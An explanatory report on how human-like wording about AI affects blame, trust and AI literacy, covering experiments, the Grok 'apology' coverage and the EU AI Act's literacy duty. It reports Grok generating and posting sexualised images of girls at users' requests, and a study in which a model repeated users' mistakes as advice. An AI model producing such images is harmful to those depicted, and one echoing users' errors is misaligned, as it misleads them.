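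The articles would need to cover AI agents as well as chatbots and recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues' LLM articles dated from 2024 or earlier and were mostly about systems that answer questions, but people now argue over news about agents that "escape" or "go rogue." The participants should include many people who have never used a chatbot. They should read a short article every few days for a couple of months, because people don't form a picture of AI in one sitting.

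At the end, and again some weeks later, the researchers would measure four things separately:

- mind attribution, with a list of capacities like the one Chen and colleagues used;
- factual understanding, including whether people think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database or that an employee ordered what an agent did;
- prediction of what an agent will do next, where defenders of human terms expect readers of plain articles to do worse;
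- reliance on a system that is sometimes wrong.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Chen and colleagues planned their first study to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which takes about 90 people per group. Researchers would need about 525 people for each version, or 2,100 in all, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They would have to recruit more than that to allow for people who stop reading before the two months are up.

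## Does the wording change whom people blame and how much they trust the system?

Critics of anthropomorphic language expect it to shift blame from people to the AI system and to make readers trust the system too much. But a person could believe that an AI system thinks and still blame its maker when it fails, or still check its answers. Experiments support the prediction about blame more than the one about trust, although the people who escape blame aren't always the ones critics expect.

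### An AI artist and a human one

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The auction house had promoted it as "not the product of a human mind". But a Paris collective called Obvious, which received all the money, had selected, printed and marketed the image. It had apparently used lightly adapted code that Robbie Barrat, then 19, had put online.

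In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people assign credit and responsibility for a picture made with AI. At least 320 people read about the picture. Some read a version that described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and others read one that described the AI as the artist. The outcome also varied: the picture either succeeded at auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine.

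Participants rated how responsible the AI was, as well as four human parties: the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who picked the image, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work supplied its training data. They also divided a $400,000 prize or fine among the humans. The table shows what changed when the text described the AI as an artist. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics assuming the two groups were the same size.

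| Party | Responsibility | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Up by about 0.3 | Not asked |
| Technologist | Up by about 0.4 | Up by about 0.5 |
| Artist | Down by about 0.4 | Down by about 0.6 |
| Curator | No clear change | No clear change |
| Crowd | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw the AI as human-like held the artist who used it less responsible and the technologist who invented it more responsible, for both prizes and fines. A bank that buys a loan-scoring system is in much the same position as the artist, and its supplier is closer to the technologist. If the result carries over, saying "the AI decided to reject the loan" would shift responsibility from the bank to the supplier. The result doesn't support critics who think such sentences shield AI developers.

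The AI in the "artist" version also acted more independently than in the other version, so readers may have reasonably concluded that the human had done less of the work. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the AI's behaviour from that of the human terms. Under both descriptions, people held the artist most responsible of the four humans and the crowd least.

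### When blame has to add up to 100 percent

Whether people who blame an AI system also blame others less depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked it in two ways, using data collected in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Joo first had 180 people each read three stories adapted from real incidents, such as one about an AI that gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines. They rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale and divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned the AI only 8 percent. Each extra point on the mind scale went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. These are correlations, so they can't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused people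 to assign responsibility differently.

To test the cause, Joo then gave some of 163 new participants a story in which the AI had a biography. The vaccine system became Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, owned a dog and named *Star Wars* as his favourite film. This time people rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. With the biography, they blamed the AI more without blaming the company or the programmer less. The AI's rating rose from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, as did the programmer's, from 5.78 to 6.13, though chance could explain these last two increases.

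Joo again used percentages in an experiment on 101 people, who read about a video company whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Half of them read a version that described the AI as a fun-loving guitarist called Tony who could "make intentional decisions".

| Party | Share of responsibility, plain AI | Share of responsibility, "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
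| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The changes for the AI and the company were each about a third of a standard deviation. Both only just reached statistical significance, and only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

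When participants must divide blame into shares that total 100 percent, any increase in the AI's share lowers someone else's. A participant who thinks that the AI did wrong and that the company is fully to blame for letting it can't express both views. Separate ratings allow this, and in those ratings the AI's biography did not reduce the company's blame. The fall in the company's share is therefore weak evidence that people had excused the company.

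Joo's texts described AI in far more human terms than ordinary reporting does, including a claim that a vaccine system owned a dog. Even so, when people had to divide responsibility, the AI's average share never exceeded about a tenth.

Seeing a mind in a machine can also make people more lenient. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Young and Monroe in which people who saw a more sophisticated mind in a self-driving car were less likely to blame it for hitting a pedestrian. Joo adds that people in that study who saw a capacity for feeling in an AI also tended to trust its decisions more. The difference may come from the stories. Young and Monroe used moral dilemmas, where a reader who credits the car with a mind can suppose that it had weighed the options and chosen for a reason. Exposing a small child to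 violent videos is plainly wrong, so crediting the AI with a mind only makes the act seem worse.

Using an AI doesn't seem to excuse the user either. *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* reports an experiment in which 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore answered questions about people who produce helpful or harmful text with an LLM. British participants blamed a person more for harmful text produced with an LLM than without one. However, the experiment varied the tool people used, not the words describing it.

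### Changing a single word

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested whether calling AI "trustworthy", which Placani objects to, affects potential users. They gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", attributed to experts. Everyone then read three stories about AI that helps a driver plan a route, park or steer. Only the label differed between the two groups' stories.

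Dorsch and Deroy found no significant difference in blame or accountability between an AI described as "trustworthy" and one described as "reliable". Average blame was 3.50 out of 5 for the trustworthy AI and 3.52 for the reliable one, and accountability was 3.47 and 3.53. They had predicted that people would blame the trustworthy AI less. Hou and colleagues similarly found that removing human terms from articles did not change how readers ranked the responsibility of users, developers and AI systems.

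So a text that presents an AI as a character or an independent artist can make people blame the AI more, but nobody has shown that a few human verbs or a friendly adjective have that effect. We can't tell from the experiments where the threshold lies, and most news stories fall between Dorsch and Deroy's single word and Joo's guitarist.

### Trusting what the description promises

The label also had little effect on trust. People who read about "trustworthy" AI were no more likely to trust automotive AI in general, think it competent or intend to use it. They agreed more that it cares about our well-being, and their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.6 times as high. They were also slightly more likely to think it would be easy to learn to use, but this result barely reached significance and was one of eight the researchers tested.

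The first effect is the kind of mistake critics fear, since a parking system doesn't care about anyone. But participants had just read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may have been repeating the definition. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that if "trustworthy" doesn't make people more willing to use a system, companies and lawmakers lose nothing by writing "reliable", which is a claim engineers can test.

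Inie and colleagues tested whether human-like wording in fuller product descriptions affects trust. They invented eight pairs of products, including tutors, drones and health checkers, and wrote two short advertisements for each product, one human-like and one plain. Each participant saw the human-like text for one product in a pair and the plain text for the other. Some participants chose which product they would rather trust themselves, some chose which would give its users better results, and some did both. On both questions, participants chose the product with the human-like text 51 percent of the time, about what one would expect if the wording made no difference.

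The exceptions depended on the product. People chose one recommendation system over its rival 70 percent of the time when it had the human-like text and 58 percent when it had the plain text. For a personal assistant, the figures were 66 and 55 percent. For drones, the plain text did better at first, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the study with a different kind of human term. Inie and colleagues also report an exception for two legal tools, but it mostly reflects the unequal numbers of people who saw each combination of texts.

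The two studies included 32 comparisons between single pairs across the two questions. Five looked significant, when one or two would be expected to by chance. The preference for human-like recommendation systems and assistants is probably real, because it appeared in the same direction in both studies. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like texts when choosing for themselves. Gender, education, social status and computer knowledge made no clear difference, so there is no sign in these results that people who know little about computers are easier to sway.

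Participants' comments suggest that many were thinking about what could go wrong. One trusted AI more with transporting goods than with transporting people, and another preferred a product that dealt with hobbies to one that dealt with money. Many distrusted both products and picked the less dangerous one. Everyone had to choose, so the study couldn't measure how much anybody trusted either product. It also couldn't measure reliance, because the products didn't exist. Chen and colleagues measured reliance and found that their video presenting LLMs as companions made almost no difference to how often people followed an LLM's answers.

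### Grok's "apology"

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. On 28 December, at a user's request, Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls and posted it in a public reply. Within days, news outlets around the world reported that Grok had apologised.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) traces the text to a user who had prompted Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The resulting note expressed deep regret, called the image a failure in safeguards and said xAI was reviewing the matter. When someone asked for "a defiant non-apology" instead, Grok generated a message telling critics to log off if they couldn't handle innovation. Its replies to other users said that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were "urgently fixing them".

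xAI itself responded quite differently, answering questions from Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies" (Mishra and Sriram, 2026, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*). The Canadian broadcaster CTV got the same reply when it asked whether a spokesperson or the AI had written Grok's statement. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that X's safety account did comment. The account said that X removes illegal material and suspends accounts, and it repeated a warning from Musk that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, but it accepted no fault.

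Outlets worded the story in several ways:

- Reuters wrote "Grok says" in its headline, which it later changed.
- Newsweek's headline began "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes".
- CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility".
- The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* turned the output into a confession by the company, although the article mentioned that a user had demanded the apology.
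- Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* explained that the "apology" came from a user's prompt and not from xAI.

"Apologizes" is the most human of these words, but mistaking who was speaking is the more serious error. "Grok says" can mislead even a reader who is certain that chatbots have no feelings, because it suggests an official statement, as "the White House says" does. CBS News quoted an executive at RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, who criticised "xAI saying" that the cases were isolated, a claim that had come from Grok's output. The executive held the company responsible, as critics of human terms would want, but for a statement the company hadn't made.

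Whether or not Grok is conscious, its text was not an apology from xAI. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) sets out the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a full apology, which include the right feelings, the standing to accept blame and a commitment to reform. A press officer who feels nothing can still apologise for a company, because the company has authorised the statement and people can hold the company to any promises in it. Nobody at xAI is known to have authorised Grok's text. Five days after the reports of urgent fixes, according to Techdirt, *Wired* counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

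An explanation from the company would have looked more like the one that followed an earlier Grok failure in July 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It traced the unwanted output to particular lines in the chatbot's instructions, including one telling it to reply "just like a human". Outsiders could judge that explanation and ask who had written the lines.

### One headline rewritten

Newsweek's full headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". A reporter with the same facts could have written:

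> Musk's xAI offers no explanation after Grok makes sexualised image of girls at user's request

The new version, four words longer, shows that a company was involved, that journalists were still waiting for its account, and that a person had asked for the image. It also no longer suggests that someone had accepted fault. Grok is still the subject of "makes", which is fair because the software did generate the image. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* goes further and proposes leading with the company's "Legacy Media Lies" reply.

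That essay calls the original headlines a gift to technology companies. The headlines gave readers false information about what xAI had said and was doing, but it is less clear that they protected the company. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* above a report that users blamed Musk and xAI's developers. The speaker of Poland's parliament complained that "Grok lately is stripping people" while calling for a law to make it easier for authorities to remove content. Officials in Britain, France, India and elsewhere addressed their demands to X. The New York Times (2026) reported that X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January and later announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

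Plain language can also help a company avoid blame. Musk's warning to users was a reply to a post that compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*. The post's point was that a tool has no will and only carries out commands. Bender and Inie could accept that description of the software, but here it drew attention to the users and away from the company that decided what Grok would refuse. When Epstein and colleagues described an AI as a tool, people likewise held its user more responsible and its inventor less.

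### Blame in a survey and responsibility in law

Legal liability depends on duties, evidence and who can answer for a breach, so a survey respondent who gives an AI 10 percent of the blame doesn't reduce anyone's liability by 10 percent. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, for instance, a social network must remove child sexual abuse material when it becomes aware of it. Grok can't pay a fine, and X has that duty whatever share of the blame the public would assign to Grok.

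The law can also hold one party responsible without reducing another's responsibility. Malaysia's communications regulator investigated X users and planned to summon a company representative. This is closer to Joo's separate ratings than to the shares that had to total 100 percent. In Joo's ratings, people blamed the AI more without blaming the company less. Epstein and colleagues warn against turning public opinion about accountability directly into policy, though they think it can help policymakers predict how people will react.

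Wording can affect political responsibility more easily because that responsibility depends on whether people keep asking questions. Voters who believe that a company has apologised and is fixing the problem have less reason to contact a representative. None of these experiments measured whether people complained, voted differently or stopped using a product, so they can't show how large that effect is. Officials can also check for themselves. After Grok's output announced urgent fixes, the British regulator Ofcom asked X and xAI what steps they had taken.

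## Does more AI literacy correct the picture?

If people have false beliefs about AI, an obvious remedy is to teach them how it works, and critics of anthropomorphic language see plainer wording as part of that teaching. The remedy rests on three claims that people often run together:

- Describing AI in human terms lowers AI literacy.
- People with low AI literacy are more open to seeing AI in human terms.
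- Teaching people about AI corrects false beliefs about what it intends, what it feels and whether it can be responsible for what it does.

The claim that human terms lower literacy has the least direct support. None of the experiments on wording tested whether readers knew less afterward about how AI works. Also, the most common mistake in the Searchlight survey was believing that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database, which treats it as a machine rather than a person. Researchers have studied the other two claims more closely, but have usually measured something slightly different, such as willingness to use AI or reliance on its answers.

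### Who wants to use AI

Most people expect those who understand AI to be the keenest on it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 301 people online, and 64 percent predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more. They also surveyed 36 executives at a major European insurance company, all of whom would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

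The main studies mostly found the opposite. The correlations below come from the published test statistics. A correlation of −1 would mean that receptivity fell in exact proportion as literacy rose, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

| Study | Who took part | Measure of AI receptivity | Correlation with literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements, such as that AI products make life easier | −0.60 |
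| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, chosen to represent the country | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 people online | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |
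| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the tasks |

The comparison of countries has the largest correlation but is the hardest to interpret. It measured literacy with an index of AI "talent", based on job titles, programming activity and coursework. A country can have many specialists while most of its people know little about AI. Receptivity was about 6 percentage points lower in countries with twice the index score, or a little under 4 points lower after the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, education and income.

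In the other studies, each person took a multiple-choice test of 25 or 17 questions. Study 4 is the best guide to the American public. In that study, each extra correct answer out of 25 was associated with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale, so a person who got 18 right would on average score half a point lower than one who got 13. Literacy explained about 10 percent of the variation in receptivity in Study 4, but only half a percent in Study 5. Literacy predicts receptivity fairly consistently, but often weakly.

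Study 3 makes it less likely that the link between AI literacy and AI use is due only to some other factor. People who did well on the AI test also tended to do well on a general knowledge test covering history, biology, geography and literature (a correlation of 0.51). But people with lower AI literacy still used AI more often after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology, desire for autonomy and gender.

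### Magic, awe and the choice of task

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to the feeling that AI is magical. Someone who doesn't know how software could judge whether a joke is funny may assume that it has a sense of humour, and be astonished. Someone who knows about pattern matching can explain the result without assuming that the software has a sense of humour, so the astonishment fades, as it does when an audience learns how a magic trick works.

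To test this, the researchers asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower literacy agreed more, and in Study 4 this statistically accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of the link between lower literacy and greater receptivity to AI. In Study 5 they also reported more awe. They were more open to using AI even though they thought it less capable and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity.

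Their explanation predicts that the link should weaken for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In Study 6, it was weaker for tasks that people thought needed abilities humans share with machines, such as logic and calculation. Study 7 tested this with pairs of tasks from the same field, such as writing an opinionated editorial and checking the sources for a news story. For tasks that seemed to need human qualities, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower for each additional correct answer out of 17. For the other tasks, the link reversed, and preference was 0.08 points higher for each additional correct answer.

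These results make it plausible that human terms influence people with low AI literacy more than others, but they don't test it. Tully and colleagues didn't have participants read human-like descriptions of AI, and they measured awe and a sense of magic rather than whether people attributed a mind to AI. Inie and colleagues did vary product descriptions, and participants' knowledge of computers made no clear difference to which products they trusted.

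Loneliness and the wish to explain things, both part of Epley and colleagues' theory, may affect who sees a mind in a machine, and a lesson on how LLMs work won't make anyone less lonely. Age and culture may matter too. Dreksler and colleagues cite studies in which children and younger adults were more likely to see minds in machines than older adults, and others that found more mind attribution in China and Japan than in countries such as the United States and Germany.

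### Would explaining AI put people off?

Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. They suggest that companies selling to people with low AI literacy may benefit from "promoting an aura of magic around AI" by emphasising how the product imitates human traits. They add that this is not a call to exploit these customers, and that companies should design products with the customers' welfare in mind.

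Bender and Inie cite the same link between low literacy and receptivity as a reason to stop describing AI in human terms. They could agree with Tully and colleagues on all the numbers in the studies, but they disagree about whether a fall in receptivity is a loss. If a customer no longer wants a product after learning how it works, the seller loses a sale, but the customer may have made a better decision. The customer loses too if the lesson puts them off something useful, such as software that helps a doctor detect a disease early.

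None of these studies taught participants about AI, so they can't show that teaching would reduce its appeal. Tully and colleagues say future research should test this, because changing people's literacy takes time and effort. If the pattern in Study 7 reflects what people know, teaching might change what they use AI for more than how much they use it. For example, they might become less keen to have AI write an opinion piece and more willing to let it check sources.

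A companion chatbot is also hard to defend if it appeals to customers only while they believe it cares about them. Tully and colleagues' suggestion about emulating human characteristics comes close to recommending the wording that Bender and Inie want to remove. A company could follow that suggestion honestly by describing a natural-sounding voice as a feature, but not by implying that the chatbot has feelings.

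### What the tests count as correct

Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy mostly with questions that have right answers, such as what training data is for and which technology creates convincing fake videos of people. But some of the questions are about disputed claims about AI, and the answers scored as correct don't always favor the same side.

The researchers built the 17-question test from questions that Claude and ChatGPT had written. One asks in which area AI "typically excels". The correct answer is pattern recognition, so a person who chooses creativity, moral reasoning or emotional understanding loses a mark. Someone might choose "emotional understanding" because chatbots often write comforting replies, without thinking that chatbots feel anything. Another question asks which form of intelligence involves emotional understanding and social skills. The correct answer is "human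 intelligence", and "animal intelligence" is marked wrong, though many dog owners would say that dogs have these abilities too.

A question about who is "primarily responsible for the ethical considerations of an AI system" has a similar problem. The answer scored as correct is human developers, but that is a position on moral responsibility. A person who thinks a bank should answer for the loan software it chooses to use might pick "end-users" and be marked wrong.

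The question about programming may even put people who know more at a disadvantage. In the answer key, the correct answer is that AI systems "are programmed by computer code", and "programmed using data" is wrong. Someone who knows how much training data shapes an LLM's behaviour could easily choose the wrong answer, while someone who thinks programmers wrote rules for every reply would get it right.

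One item on the 25-question test, however, describes algorithms in human terms by calling pattern recognition a "decision-making step" that both humans and algorithms use. Bender and Inie would object to saying that an algorithm makes decisions. Several other items have little to do with AI, including one on American health-privacy law and one on where to store passwords.

The slanted items probably don't explain the main result. Tully and colleagues split each test into technical questions and questions about limitations and ethics, and lower scores on either part were associated with higher receptivity. On the 17-question test, each correct answer about limitations and ethics was associated with receptivity 0.07 points lower, and each correct technical answer with receptivity 0.04 points lower. The slanted items may therefore make the link look somewhat stronger, but the link remains without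 most of them.

These test questions would matter more in a study of whether AI-literate people attribute less of a mind to AI. If the test deducts marks for crediting AI with emotional understanding, high scorers will tend to attribute fewer emotions to it, whatever else they know.

School surveys can have the same fault. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) counted agreement with "AI systems lack common sense reasoning compared to humans" as part of understanding AI. This claim about performance becomes harder to defend as models improve. For most of the other statements in that part of the survey, pupils rated how well they thought they understood AI, so their answers measured confidence as much as knowledge.

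A fairer question would have an answer that both sides could accept. For example, a test could ask what it shows when a chatbot writes that it is lonely. Both Anil Seth and someone who thinks conscious AI may already exist could accept the correct answer, that the sentence alone is poor evidence of loneliness.

### What teaching has changed

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2021 study by Stefania Druga and Amy Ko, which Ozturk and colleagues describe. Children in the study trained their own machine-learning models and used them in programs they wrote. They became more sceptical of what smart devices can do, and more likely to attribute a device's behaviour to its human programmers rather than to the device.

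Critics of human terms want this kind of change, and the new view is accurate for a small model trained on examples a child chose. But it could mislead children about AI agents if they conclude that a programmer must have chosen every step. A lesson for older pupils would also need to show a system doing something nobody specified.

Ozturk and colleagues ran workshops in which pupils built chatbots, tested them and looked for false answers. Middle-school pupils, aged 10 to 13, had six hours of sessions over two days, and high-school pupils, aged 14 to 18, had seven and a half hours over six weeks. Both groups rated their understanding of AI much higher afterwards. For the middle-school group, the effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 1.07, where 0.8 counts as large.

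Pupils also answered a question about whether they sometimes treat chatbots "as if they have human feelings or thoughts". Agreement rose slightly in both groups, though chance could explain the increases (p = 0.11 and 0.13 after correction for multiple tests). With only 24 middle-school and 15 high-school pupils and no control group, the study could have missed anything smaller than a fairly large change. The question is also about how pupils treat chatbots rather than what they believe about them, so someone who says "please" to a chatbot out of habit might agree.

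The workshop may have encouraged pupils to think of chatbots as human-like. Pupils gave each chatbot a character and a personality, and set sliders for "confidence" and "assertiveness". One pupil, who had deliberately built a chatbot that gave wrong answers, explained that it had to "know that they're right, even if they're not". This pupil had chosen the setting and knew where the behaviour came from, but still described it in human terms. Teachers who want to know whether a lesson worked should ask pupils who or what caused the chatbot's behaviour, not just listen for words like "know".

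Some of the younger pupils also had an unusual idea of trust. The middle-school group built 34 hobby chatbots, ten of which were meant to give incorrect or nonsensical replies. One pupil argued that two chatbots, one of them designed to be wrong, were trustworthy because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". People trust tools in this way. It doesn't require believing that the chatbot is honest, but it would be a poor guide to whether to believe what the chatbot says.

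Short explanations for older students and adults have had mixed results. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, neither a video on how LLMs work nor one on what they are useful for lowered mind attribution. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether an explanation changes what people do with AI's answers. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that explained that it predicts the next token, described its limitations and gave advice on using it. Everyone then worked on eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

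| | Brief introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a correct recommendation | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in accepted errors could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. Across all eight puzzles, students who read the longer text misjudged ChatGPT's recommendation 43 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the others. Those who read the longer text still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They seem to have learned to distrust ChatGPT without learning to spot its mistakes, though a study of 36 people is too small to be conclusive.

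More specific advice may work better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Ozturk and colleagues report that in research by Van Brummelen and colleagues, children's trust changed most when they learned where a conversational system gets its information.

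Longer teaching that includes practice also looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that, in a study of 116 pupils, a two-hour workshop improved how they questioned and judged an LLM's answers in a science task. Pupils' self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict how well they did. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and how to write prompts, then studied how a model responded to their mistakes over several exchanges. After the training, the model less often repeated a user's incorrect ranking as advice, but users' errors still appeared in its replies.

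These trials measured reliance and skill, but not whether anyone thought the system had a mind. Improving how people use AI doesn't guarantee that they will see it more accurately, or vice versa. Ozturk and colleagues cite a review by Hoehl and colleagues, which found that older children are less likely than younger ones to see machines as human-like but more likely to trust the information machines provide. A school that wants pupils to check a chatbot's answers should teach them to do so, because persuading them that it has no feelings may not lead them to check.

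### Can a false belief be useful?

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, argues that a person who wrongly thinks a chatbot is conscious would not always be better off knowing the truth. In a sense that the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti developed, an irrational belief is "epistemically innocent" if it helps the person gain knowledge or understanding in some significant way and no less irrational belief available to them would do the same.

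Peters applies this to a first-time user with low AI literacy who meets a fluent chatbot and concludes that it is conscious. If the user would change their mind when given good evidence, Peters considers the belief reasonable even if it is false. The harder case is a user who keeps the belief after an expert denies it. The denial makes no sense to them because they know of nothing else that could produce such replies. The belief gives them a coherent explanation, and Peters argues that it also reduces their uncertainty and supports the curiosity and confidence they need to learn more.

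Peters offers no data showing that users who think a chatbot is conscious learn more, and the belief could just as easily hinder their learning. They may ask the chatbot why it made a mistake and accept the answer as a first-hand account, when the model may have generated a plausible story.

The condition that no better belief is available is even harder to meet. A user can take the intentional stance towards a chatbot without believing that it is conscious, and would get much the same confidence and ease of use. Mechanical explanations aren't unfamiliar to most people either. Respondents to the Searchlight survey who thought that ChatGPT uses a database or a script were mistaken, but they had made sense of it without assuming that it is conscious.

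Some people may still be unable to make sense of any alternative, and Peters is right that they deserve little blame. Peters places more of the responsibility on developers who design chatbots to seem conscious. Teaching can still help, because a good explanation makes a better belief available, and the old one then no longer counts as innocent. But the difficulty of understanding the alternatives suggests that a teacher should explain how a chatbot produces its replies before saying that it probably isn't conscious, because a bare denial takes away the user's explanation without replacing it.

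Knowing about AI doesn't always prevent people from believing that a chatbot is conscious. Peters notes that lonely or grieving people may become convinced of this despite high AI literacy, because the belief helps them feel understood. Peters also discusses developers and data scientists who know how chatbots work but ignore the evidence because they profit from the belief. Peters holds these experts responsible for their mistake, since they could easily have believed something better supported.

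Peters also points out that people may say a chatbot is conscious without believing it, because they think that answer is expected or want to show support for an online community. This makes it harder to test teaching with a survey. A pupil who ticked "yes" because it seemed to be the expected answer may tick "no" for the same reason after hearing a teacher say that chatbots have no feelings. Researchers would learn more by asking again some months later, or by watching whether pupils still accept a chatbot's account of its own feelings.

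### What European law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, gives organisations that develop or use AI at work a legal duty concerning AI literacy. Its original text, quoted by Data Protection Report (2025), required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

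The EU has since weakened the duty. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. Under the amended article, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of AI literacy.

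The duty still covers organisations of every size and sector, including those that only use a chatbot. They must take account of what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. They don't need to hold formal courses, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. But the Bundesnetzagentur advises them to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. Before the amendment, another law firm, CMS, expected national authorities to start enforcing the AI Act in August 2026 and warned that people affected by poor training might sue (*European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*).

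The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition doesn't require a view on whether AI has a mind. The Bundesnetzagentur's suggested training starts with the basics of data and AI, including LLMs, then covers the systems an organisation uses and the legal and ethical questions each job raises. It doesn't mention anthropomorphism. A bank could therefore train its loan officers properly under Article 4 without discussing what the phrase "the AI decided" leaves out.

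Under the amended article, the European Commission is to publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives is to recommend common objectives. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) names two possible starting points, the DigComp framework for digital skills and an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The board could recommend that employers teach staff who is responsible for a system's output, which doesn't require settling whether machines think.

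Article 4 gives the public no right to training. Someone who is refused a bank loan, or who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, has to learn about AI some other way. The European Commission says it plans to raise awareness of AI literacy and encourage a dialogue on "AI for all", but these are policy aims rather than duties on companies.
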